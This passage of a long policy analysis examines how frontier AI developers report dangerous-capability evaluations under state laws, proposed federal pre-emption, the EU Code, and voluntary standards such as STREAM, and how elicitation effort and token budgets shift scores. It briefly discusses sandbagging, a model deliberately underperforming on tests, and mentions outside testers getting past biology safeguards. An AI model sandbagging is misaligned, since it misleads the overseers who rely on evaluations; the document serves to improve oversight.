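| Penalty for not making the company filing | None | $1,000 a day, imposed by the office | $1,000 a day, imposed by the state emergency management agency |

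The separate filing identifies the company and contains no test results. In all three states, the penalties for a bad transparency report apply only to large developers, and these laws don't let members of the public sue over a report they think is deficient.

The fines are small for the companies involved. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.005% of that for a first missing report, compared with up to 3% in the EU. The penalty is for failing to publish "a compliant document", so a report that lacks all four summaries probably counts as one violation rather than four. A developer may worry more about bad publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general than about the fine.

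### Is a summary enough?

Supporters of short summaries can point out that testing methods change quickly. If California had listed specific tests in 2025, developers might now be reporting scores on question sets where every new model gets close to the maximum. A short list is also cheap to comply with, and the California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

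The best argument for keeping public reports short is that attackers can read them too. In the long example, the developer discloses that an outside firm got past its biology safeguards and that nobody outside the company has tested the repair. A regulator should know this, but it could also give someone who wants help with a pathogen a reason to start with that model.

But these arguments justify less secrecy than the law allows. A statute could require the score, the tested version, the tools and the developer's threshold without naming any test. The cost argument is weak for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because they have already done the tests and the long report above has fewer than 300 words. Attackers can't learn how to make a virus from a score of 63%, and the laws already let developers redact details that would endanger the public.

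Optional disclosure also puts candid developers at a disadvantage. If one developer publishes the long report and its rival publishes the short one, the first looks more dangerous even if the rival's results were worse, because journalists will write about the network takeovers it disclosed. A required minimum would remove much of this disadvantage. SB 53 made reporting mandatory, but a developer can still comply with four vague sentences. It seems reasonable to keep the details of broken safeguards out of public reports, but leaving out the main results is much harder to justify.

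### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override state laws by statute (pre-emption), but it has not yet done so for these three laws. The main attempts to override them over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

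The December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already displaces state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

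EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. Its argument about the president's order is strong, because the order can tell federal lawyers to sue but can't repeal a state statute. Courts would have to decide whether the commission's theory is right. They didn't get the chance in Colorado, where the Justice Department and xAI both sued over the state's law, because the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. A state can therefore give up requirements under federal pressure without losing a case, although Colorado may have had other reasons.

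Congress is the more serious threat to the state reports. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It had a three-year pre-emption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the clause could override all three frontier laws.

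The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to exclude them.

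The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace the state reports with a federal one that has nearly the same contents. It requires information on each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results, in a machine-readable format. Unlike the state laws, it doesn't limit this requirement to large developers, but the assessments are again those made under a framework, which only large developers must have. The bill later calls the required information "summaries", so a developer could probably still be brief. The penalties would be much higher, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A report 30 days late could bring a penalty of $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

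A developer can already use one transparency report in all three states, with an added data file for Illinois. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, and the trade group CCIA also wants a single rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Their argument is weak for transparency reports, though it may be a good one for AI rules in general.

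The bill hasn't advanced far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor" pre-emption, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. California's transparency report requirement might not pass that test, because it requires about the same contents as the federal one and carries lower fines. Nobody has settled who would make the comparison, or whether they would compare whole laws or single duties.

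### Compelled speech

A court could also strike down the reporting duties under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. In *Zauderer* (1985), it upheld a disclosure rule for lawyers' advertising because the information was factual and uncontroversial and the rule wasn't unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

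The seven facts look safe under either case. The four summaries are more open to attack because they include judgements, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", rather than just facts, such as "The model answered 63% of the questions correctly". A developer could object to publishing its judgements on a subject that the state has defined. California would answer that developers report only what they found under frameworks they wrote themselves, and that a model's ability to help make a weapon is a safety property of a product. That answer seems fairly strong, but no one can be sure that a court would treat a transparency report like an advertisement or a product label. Since the long report above consists mostly of facts and the short one mostly of judgements, a law that required specific results might be easier to defend than one that requires a summary of a risk assessment, as long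 as it didn't become too burdensome.

The lawsuits that Broadband Breakfast describes concern Colorado's law, not the three frontier laws. Its article is about pre-emption, so there may be free-speech cases against the three laws that it doesn't mention. If a developer won such a case, the court might not strike out the whole transparency report requirement. All three laws are severable, meaning that if a court strikes out one part, the rest stays in force. If a court rejected only the summaries, developers would still have to publish the seven facts.

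## Reporting standards proposed by researchers and evaluators

Researchers, professional evaluators and an industry body have written their own lists of what a report should contain. These lists are voluntary but much more specific than the state and EU laws. The state laws let a developer keep its public report very short, and the EU's longer list of requirements applies to a document that goes to a regulator. A regulator deciding what a good report looks like would probably start with the voluntary lists.

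### STREAM, a checklist for biology and chemistry tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out the most detailed of these lists. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Two of its eight authors work at METR, two at GovAI and two at SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks. None listed an AI developer as their employer, but they consulted 23 experts on drafts, including staff from frontier AI companies.

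STREAM applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure skills relevant to chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability; one sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how often graders agreed |
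| Elicitation | 3 | Version tested; safeguards switched on; prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; margin of error; results under other conditions |
| Comparison with people | 5 | Who the people were; how they scored; what time and tools they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; time between results and release; disagreements among staff |

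Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller version. For example, a developer that compares its model with human experts must give their number and qualifications to meet the minimum, and must also explain how it recruited them to meet the fuller version. The fuller version earns one point, the minimum alone earns half a point, and anything less earns nothing. The information has to be in the report itself, so a reference to another paper that describes the experts doesn't count.

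The virology developer's published sentence, which stated only that the model scored below specialists without external tools, would probably score zero under STREAM because it omits the prompts, the number of attempts and the number of virologists. The longer of the two fictional transparency reports would do better, with full marks for the number of questions and for giving results with and without the search tool, but none for the margin of error, the grading or a sample question. Most readers would call that report candid, so STREAM sets a high bar.

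McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. That seems too strict, because an outside expert could still judge most of what matters if a report lacked only the statistic on agreement between graders.

To make reporting easier, they provide a three-page template of fill-in-the-blank sentences. One part covers facts that apply to all the tests, such as whether the tested version "was / was not identical" to the released one. The developer fills in the other part once for each test. They also wrote sample answers for a fictional model, Apex 2.7. It scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan and use tools. With longer time limits and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. The 15 experts in the sample comparison average 62%, so Apex is either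 well below the experts or slightly above them, depending on the conditions. The sample text includes all of these figures, so readers can decide which conditions are realistic.

Another sample answer mentions 12 assessments of possible attacks that the developer can't describe for security reasons. Readers don't get the results, but they learn that the assessments exist and that the developer treated them as important evidence.

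STREAM is less effective against omitted results because scorers apply most of its criteria to tests that already appear in the report. A developer could run five biology benchmarks, report four, and get full marks on all four. One criterion requires developers to describe other important evidence, but only for full credit. The virology developer's missing uplift study is outside STREAM's scope because version 1 covers only benchmarks and gives just preliminary advice on uplift studies. The EU Code handles omissions much better because it requires "all results", though STREAM does more to make each reported result understandable.

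McCaslin and colleagues expected STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but no extension or second version seems to have appeared by December 2026. The lack of an update matters more as models improve, because models were already scoring near the maximum on many biology benchmarks in 2025 and developers have to rely more on types of tests that STREAM doesn't cover.

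### How three reports from spring 2025 scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard all three researchers had helped write. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, then all three settled their differences in a meeting and sent the results to the company for comment. Only one did the first scoring of the Gemini report, because time was short.

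| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria are alternatives. For example, the six criteria on how people or models graded the answers do not apply to a multiple-choice test.

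Reed and colleagues also recorded the best practice across the three reports for each of 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Companies often left out information that a competitor had published. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. It is hard to see a security reason for either omission.

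Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published human results, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. They note that the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favors Gemini.

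A test's format can also hide progress. OpenAI reported 59% on the virology test for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using questions with a single correct choice. A reader of the o3 report in April 2025 might well have concluded that the models' virology skills had stopped improving. But when SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

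These scores reflect reporting practice in spring 2025. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. They recommend that others repeat the exercise on newer system cards, which would be necessary before using these figures to criticise a developer in 2026.

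### Registering tests in advance

Medical and social scientists often register a study before they run it by depositing a plan that states what they will measure and how they will interpret it. This makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing the data. McCaslin and colleagues want AI developers to do something similar. Their sample text describes a company that told the British and American government institutes, before testing, what would move its model into a higher risk tier. At least three of five conditions had to hold. One was that novices with the model improved by 30 percentage points or more, and another was that attackers got past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

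This would have helped in the virology example. If the developer had registered a 60% threshold for its best-equipped run, it could not have quietly based its conclusion on the 47% run. If it had also registered the list of biology tests it planned, the institute would have noticed in June that the uplift study was missing. Under STREAM, the developer registers its interpretation rather than a complete list of tests. STREAM also gives full credit to a developer that registered nothing, as long as the developer admits this and states what would have changed its conclusion.

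Registering a plan in advance is difficult because frontier testing is less predictable than a drug trial. A tool may break, the model may change during training, or someone may think of a better prompt. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. Reed and colleagues suggest registering only an indicative set of results that would signal a large increase in risk. This seems a reasonable compromise because even a loose plan gives a regulator something to compare with the final report. In 2025 Anthropic already published thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't specify how it would decide when some results were high and others low.

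### What should stay private

The industry's own answer to the worry that public reports might help attackers is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, worries about information hazards, where published details are useful to an attacker, and attention hazards, where publicity alerts people to a possible attack. It recommends three levels of disclosure:

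1. The public learns the purpose and general method of a test, which models the developer tested, a sample question, the main results and the study's limitations.
2. Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies also get full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and analysis, and elicitation techniques.
3. Only those who need to act on it, such as the developer itself and sometimes a government agency, get specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets.

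The tier can depend on the result for eight of the Forum's 18 kinds of information, including the main findings. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, a developer may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts think a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more than usual, so that outsiders can check the claim.

This is somewhat reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model can't do is unlikely to help anyone misuse it. But the public would then get the most detailed reports on the least dangerous models. Developers could also easily interpret the exception too broadly. For example, a developer could cite it to withhold the 63% virology score, though its case would be weak because the Forum generally advises publishing a model's accuracy and risk level.

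The danger of disclosure doesn't explain all the gaps in the 2025 reports. The Forum would make a sample question public, with the name of the virus removed if necessary. None of the three reports included one, although all three companies are founding members of the Forum. STREAM and the Forum disagree more substantially about elicitation. STREAM requires developers to publish their prompts, tools and computing limits unless they are sensitive, while the Forum would generally share such details only with trusted experts. The Forum acknowledges that many experts disagree, and suggests that developers could safely publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

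STREAM handles sensitive details better. A developer can withhold them from the public without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Readers then have the body's word that the details exist and are adequate, but they still have to trust that body, which may have had only a few days to review them.

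Governments have mostly offered advice. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a blog post for an international network of government institutes, addressed to developers as well as outside testers. The default, it argues, should be as much transparency as possible. An evaluator should at minimum state:

- what the test is for
- how it works
- which model and settings it used
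- the limitations and statistical uncertainty of the results
- any conflicts of interest.

The institute wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. For dangerous material, it recommends that evaluators describe how they built and validated a question set instead of publishing it. It also wants evaluators to withhold part of each ordinary test set.

The institute uses "selective disclosure" as a term of approval for this withholding, and applies it only to omissions that prevent misuse or keep a test usable. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the field's open questions include what evaluators should share and how flexible their report templates should be.

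### When outsiders run the tests

The sentence "An outside firm took part in the biology assessment", from the short fictional transparency report, could describe a month of unrestricted testing or an afternoon with a finished chatbot. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, addressed this ambiguity in AEF-1, a standard and checklist dated December 4, 2025 on Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, founded and chairs the network.

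SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has described how it applies the standard. It asks developers for model versions close to the final product and for versions without safety training, discloses which ones it received, and tells readers if this access wasn't enough. It discloses its funding and refuses any payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report. A developer can ask it to redact confidential business information, but can't use redactions to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.

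SecureBio also states whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. This practice is unusually useful, and developers could adopt it for their own reports with almost no effort. A reader who sees a redacted paragraph can't tell whether it contains the name of a virus or the main reason for concern, and one sentence from the evaluator would settle that without revealing the redacted text.

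*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. The checklist includes a question about whether staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the employment question. METR disclosed the talks on its own website, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the checklist question apparently did not require it to, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered "No" and left the talks out. Adding a question about jobs in the past four years and any current job talks would close most of this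 gap.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) recommends a template for reporting the context of an audit, including the access, computing power, time and money available to the auditors. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that calls on frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The signatories want these evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work.

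### How a voluntary standard can become binding

Laws sometimes refer to good professional practice without defining it, and a regulator or court can then use a voluntary standard to help decide what the law requires. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations to follow protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and the Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither mentions STREAM. If a developer used an AI model to grade a biology test and never compared its grades with an expert's, though, the AI Office could cite STREAM as evidence that careful evaluators make this comparison or explain why they haven't.

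This route is rather indirect because "state of the art" describes how developers test, while STREAM only covers how they report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed. A developer could also reply that no leading company came close to satisfying STREAM in 2025, but "state of the art" usually means the best available practice rather than the most common one, which weakens that defence.

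In California, a large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to report according to STREAM, a voluntary checklist, would therefore be legally required to do so.

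The law doesn't require a company to make that promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it. It is also unclear whether STREAM counts as an industry consensus. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers more plausibly count as one because they came out of discussions among member companies, although the Forum calls them preliminary. California's wording could therefore support the Forum's tiers, which are the less demanding of the two standards.

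If regulators relied on these standards, developers would have to report several things that neither the EU Code nor the state laws expressly mention, though most would take only a sentence each. These include the margin of error around a score, how often graders agreed, how the developer recruited and motivated its human comparison group, and whether it set its thresholds before testing. Developers would also have to disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, whether its members disagreed, and what financial ties outside testers had to the company.

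### Cost and box-ticking

Under STREAM, a benchmark with graded answers and a human comparison has to meet 18 criteria, and another five apply to the report as a whole. A report on eight such benchmarks would have up to 149 items to complete, though the developer can give some of the information once for all the tests. Safety teams often write these reports in the last days before a release, when running another test might do more good.

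Most of the items in STREAM describe work the team has already done, and McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many of them in a few sentences. Even a new human comparison isn't expensive by the standards of this industry. In their sample text, 15 experts are paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours, or at most $24,000 before bonuses. A developer that hasn't run such a study can meet STREAM's requirement by explaining why.

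A more serious objection is that the standard could encourage box-ticking. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming, and a single score out of 23 is easy to advertise. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by making their questions concrete. For example, they ask whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, so a developer can't just write that it "carefully developed" the test. They also had five people score two real reports with a draft of the standard, then clarified the wording to make scoring more consistent.

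STREAM requires developers to mention any unusual feature of the scoring that could affect the result, so the virology developer should disclose its 14 crashed runs. If it left them out, it would probably lose no points, because a scorer can only assess what is in the report and nobody outside the company would know about the crashes.

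## Reporting how hard the developer tried to draw out a capability

A crashed tool is only one reason a score can be too low. The testers may also have given the model a single try, a clumsy prompt or too little computing time.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at a certain hacking task at least 50% of the time. Its new model succeeds in 10% of attempts. As in the virology example, ten attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The model therefore meets the threshold only if it is allowed at least seven attempts, which give it a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

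Even a report that mentions "ten attempts" can be ambiguous, because the developer could truthfully report 65%, 10% or practically zero from the same ten runs, depending on how it combines them. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the average score over ten attempts is still 10%, but the model has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 0.01% chance of succeeding in most of them.

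The 65% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same 10% chance whatever happened in the others. A test with many tasks also needs the model to have the same chance on every task, which is rarely true. In the table below, the model always averages 10% on single attempts:

| How the 10% is spread over the tasks | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% chance on every task | 65% |
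| 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 45% |
| Certain success on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% |

Therefore, nobody can calculate the ten-attempt score from the single-attempt score alone. The developer has to run the extra attempts or at least publish the results for each task.

Real attackers' attempts aren't independent either. Attackers learn from failures, which improves their odds, but a company may notice the failures and lock them out. Whether ten attempts is a fair test depends on the kind of attack, so the developer should explain why it chose that number.

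### How far scores move in practice

Researchers at the British AI Security Institute (AISI) have measured several kinds of effort separately. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks from five benchmarks to six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had ten runs at every task and was told whether its answers were correct in only five of them. The researchers allowed far more tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) than is usual for most of these benchmarks, and let the model submit many answers in one run. They also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens.

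| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from submitting several answers | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million tokens) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1 to 10 million) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3 to 10 million) | +10.4 | +6.3 |
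| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 (16 to 30 million) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | +14.2 | +28.3 |

The gains are averages over the models. They are in percentage points, except for the first HealthBench figure, which is in that benchmark's own points. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because they come from only twelve problems.

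No single kind of effort works on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a computing budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing, while ten separate runs added 28 points. A developer that wrote only "we gave the model a very large computing budget" would be accurate about HealthBench but would omit the kind of effort that raised the score most.

The effect of raising the token budget also depends on where testers start. The two programming benchmarks look insensitive to budget because testers already use large budgets. When testers instead go from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on programming tasks rises by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

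Feedback also changes the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. An old worry about counting extra answers is that an attacker would have to recognise the right one. Crediting the model with its best of ten answers is easier to defend in a cyber test than in a biology test, because a hacker usually sees at once whether an attack worked, while someone troubleshooting a virology experiment may need a week in the laboratory to find out.

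Among dangerous capabilities, the effort put into drawing them out has its largest effects in cybersecurity. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would pass 50% at around 650 million tokens. This trend may not hold that far, but *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau when seven models attacked two simulated networks at different budgets.

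Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models it tested, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A developer that keeps testing new models with last year's budget will therefore tend to understate progress by more with each model.

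More effort to draw out a capability doesn't always raise scores much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in two risk areas before OpenAI released its weights. Further training raised scores substantially in one area but only slightly in the other. In the second area they also tried other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on one set of challenges. Because the paper describes what they tried, readers have a reason to believe that the low scores reflect the model and not a half-hearted test, which benefits a developer with a weak model as much as it benefits the public.

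### What Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code demands

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Under the Code's glossary, the state of the art goes beyond best practice, so matching competitors' tests isn't enough. The appendix lists four requirements.

The developer should minimise under-elicitation by adapting the computing time, limits on use, and supporting software and tools, working on its prompts, and fine-tuning the model. These are examples, so a developer could leave one out with good reason. The virology team's 47% run, with one attempt and no tools, would be hard to defend as the only run.

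A model may deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeated attempts help when a model fails by chance, but they do little against sandbagging because the model can fail deliberately every time. Fine-tuning is more promising, since it can train the model towards its best performance.

**Matching likely misusers.** The elicitation must be at least as good as what misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios could achieve. Because the developer writes those scenarios, it also influences how strict this requirement is. A curious student with a subscription can try a few prompts, while a well-funded group can hire engineers and retrain a stolen or openly available model. Wallace and colleagues specified an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Other companies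 have been vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 75% for promising to match the resources of threat actors, but notes that the framework could say more about those resources and the computing power used for fine-tuning. Without these details, nobody can check whether the company kept its promise.

The test set-up must resemble the products in which the developer plans to use the model or is considering using it. It must also reflect known uses of similar models, unless the developer can rule out using its own model in a similar way. In the virology example, the developer turned on a search tool in August. If anyone at the company was considering that tool in June, the pre-release test had to include one. If an earlier model had a search tool, the developer probably had to include one even if nobody had discussed it for the new model.

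Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities "pursuant to Appendix 3.2", so the description has to address the appendix's demands. A developer that writes "we used standard prompts and tools" hasn't explained which misusers it considered or how it looked for sandbagging, and the AI Office can ask why.

However, the Code doesn't list the numbers that the description must include. One signatory could describe its elicitation by giving the token budget and number of attempts for each test, and another by writing a paragraph about its general approach. The second description would show the AI Office what kind of effort the developer made but not how much, and the measurements above suggest that the amount of effort can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

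### Twenty working days, and enough computers

Good elicitation takes time, which is scarce just before a release. Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. Its benchmark is that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

The 20-day benchmark is an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a developer could justify spending ten days on a routine test that it has run on five earlier models. It is unclear whether a team with twelve cyber evaluations needs 20 days for each or for the whole set. The tests can run in parallel, but three engineers can't debug all twelve at once. A sensible reading is that the 20 days apply to each evaluation and may overlap if the team is large enough.

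The appendix also covers other resources:

- computing budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- adequate staffing, with people who know both the technology and the risk (a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work are among the suggested qualifications)
- engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score artificially
- access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few safeguards, where appropriate.

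The item on engineering support closely fits the virology test, where someone had to look through the results to notice that the search tool had crashed in 14 runs. Under that item, the developer is supposed to pay for that person's time.

Computing costs are a weak reason for limited testing, at least in cybersecurity. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite would cost around $3,600. Costs will be higher for longer tests and more expensive models, and hard tasks need exponentially larger budgets for each further gain. But a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to find out whether its score is still rising.

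The Model Report must describe the resources the team received, so the AI Office should be able to see if a team had only six days. The main benefit of this requirement may be that a manager who has to report such a short period to a regulator has a reason to give the team more time.

### Could a state "summary" be complete without it?

California's list of required contents for transparency reports, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, does not include elicitation. The copies of that list in New York and Illinois don't include it either. California's legislators did account for deliberate elicitation in the definition of a critical safety incident, where they made an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

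A developer could argue that it doesn't have to report how hard it tried to draw out a capability, because the legislature asked for only one detail about method, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and could have asked for others.

The opposing argument starts from the premise that a summary can leave out details but should preserve the main point. If a developer ran the virology test twice, got 47% and 63%, and reported only the 47%, it would change the main point, because the better run crossed the threshold. In that case, the elicitation effort is part of the result. But if the developer ran the test only once, without tools, "the model scored 47%" is a fair summary of everything the team found. It tells readers little about the model, but it is hard to call it incomplete. A requirement to provide "summaries" can therefore probably force a developer to disclose a contrast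 between its own runs, but probably not to reveal that it hardly tried.

A company's own framework may lead to more disclosure. California requires large developers to summarise the other steps they took to fulfil their framework for the model, so a developer whose framework promises to match the resources of likely attackers should summarise how it did so. New York's stricter wording on frameworks may strengthen this requirement. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires frameworks to describe in detail how the company assesses danger thresholds, which is difficult to do without mentioning elicitation. However, a company can avoid the extra disclosure by promising less in its framework.

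### A minimum list

Government testers have already worked out much of what a developer should record. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, published a best-practice guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it and how it affected the score. It also advises them to record the settings they discarded and to report the model's reasoning effort, how they combined repeated attempts, and whether safeguards were on.

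The guide is non-binding and is meant for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. It doesn't cover tests of agents, uplift studies or safeguard tests. But developers have better access to this information than any outsider, so they have little reason to object that the standard is too high.

Seven items would cover most of what a reader needs. The guide supports the ones on prompts and attempts. AISI has asked evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and the EU Code mentions tools, fine-tuning and staff resources. The stopping rule is an addition, for reasons explained below. The right-hand column shows what the fictional virology developer could have written about its 63% run, with some invented details:

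| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | How many versions the team tried, and on which questions | Six versions, tried on 40 practice questions that don't count towards the score |
| Tools | What the model could use, and any failures | A search tool for published papers, which crashed in 14 of 200 runs |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how the team combined them | One per question |
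| Computing budget | The limit per attempt, and how often the model reached it | 60,000 tokens, reached on 31 questions |
| Staff time | People and working days | Two people for nine days |
| Fine-tuning | Any further training, and its purpose | None, apart from a version without refusal training |
| Stopping rule | Why the team stopped, and whether the score was still rising | The schedule ended; the last change had added four points |

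Readers can learn from the column's roughly 60 words that the team had less than half the time the Code suggests, that the token limit may have reduced the model's performance, and that 63% is best read as a minimum.

The report should include the stopping rule because a team can stop at a convenient moment. If it improves its prompts until the score approaches 60% and then decides that it has done enough, every other item on the list may still look acceptable. A better rule is to continue until more effort brings little improvement. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by converting the gain from the last doubling of the token budget into a gain per tenfold increase. If the score rose from 60% to 63% in the last doubling, the rate is 3 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about ten points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak when the rate is below one point. A developer could adopt that cut-off or choose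 its own, as long as it states the cut-off beforehand.

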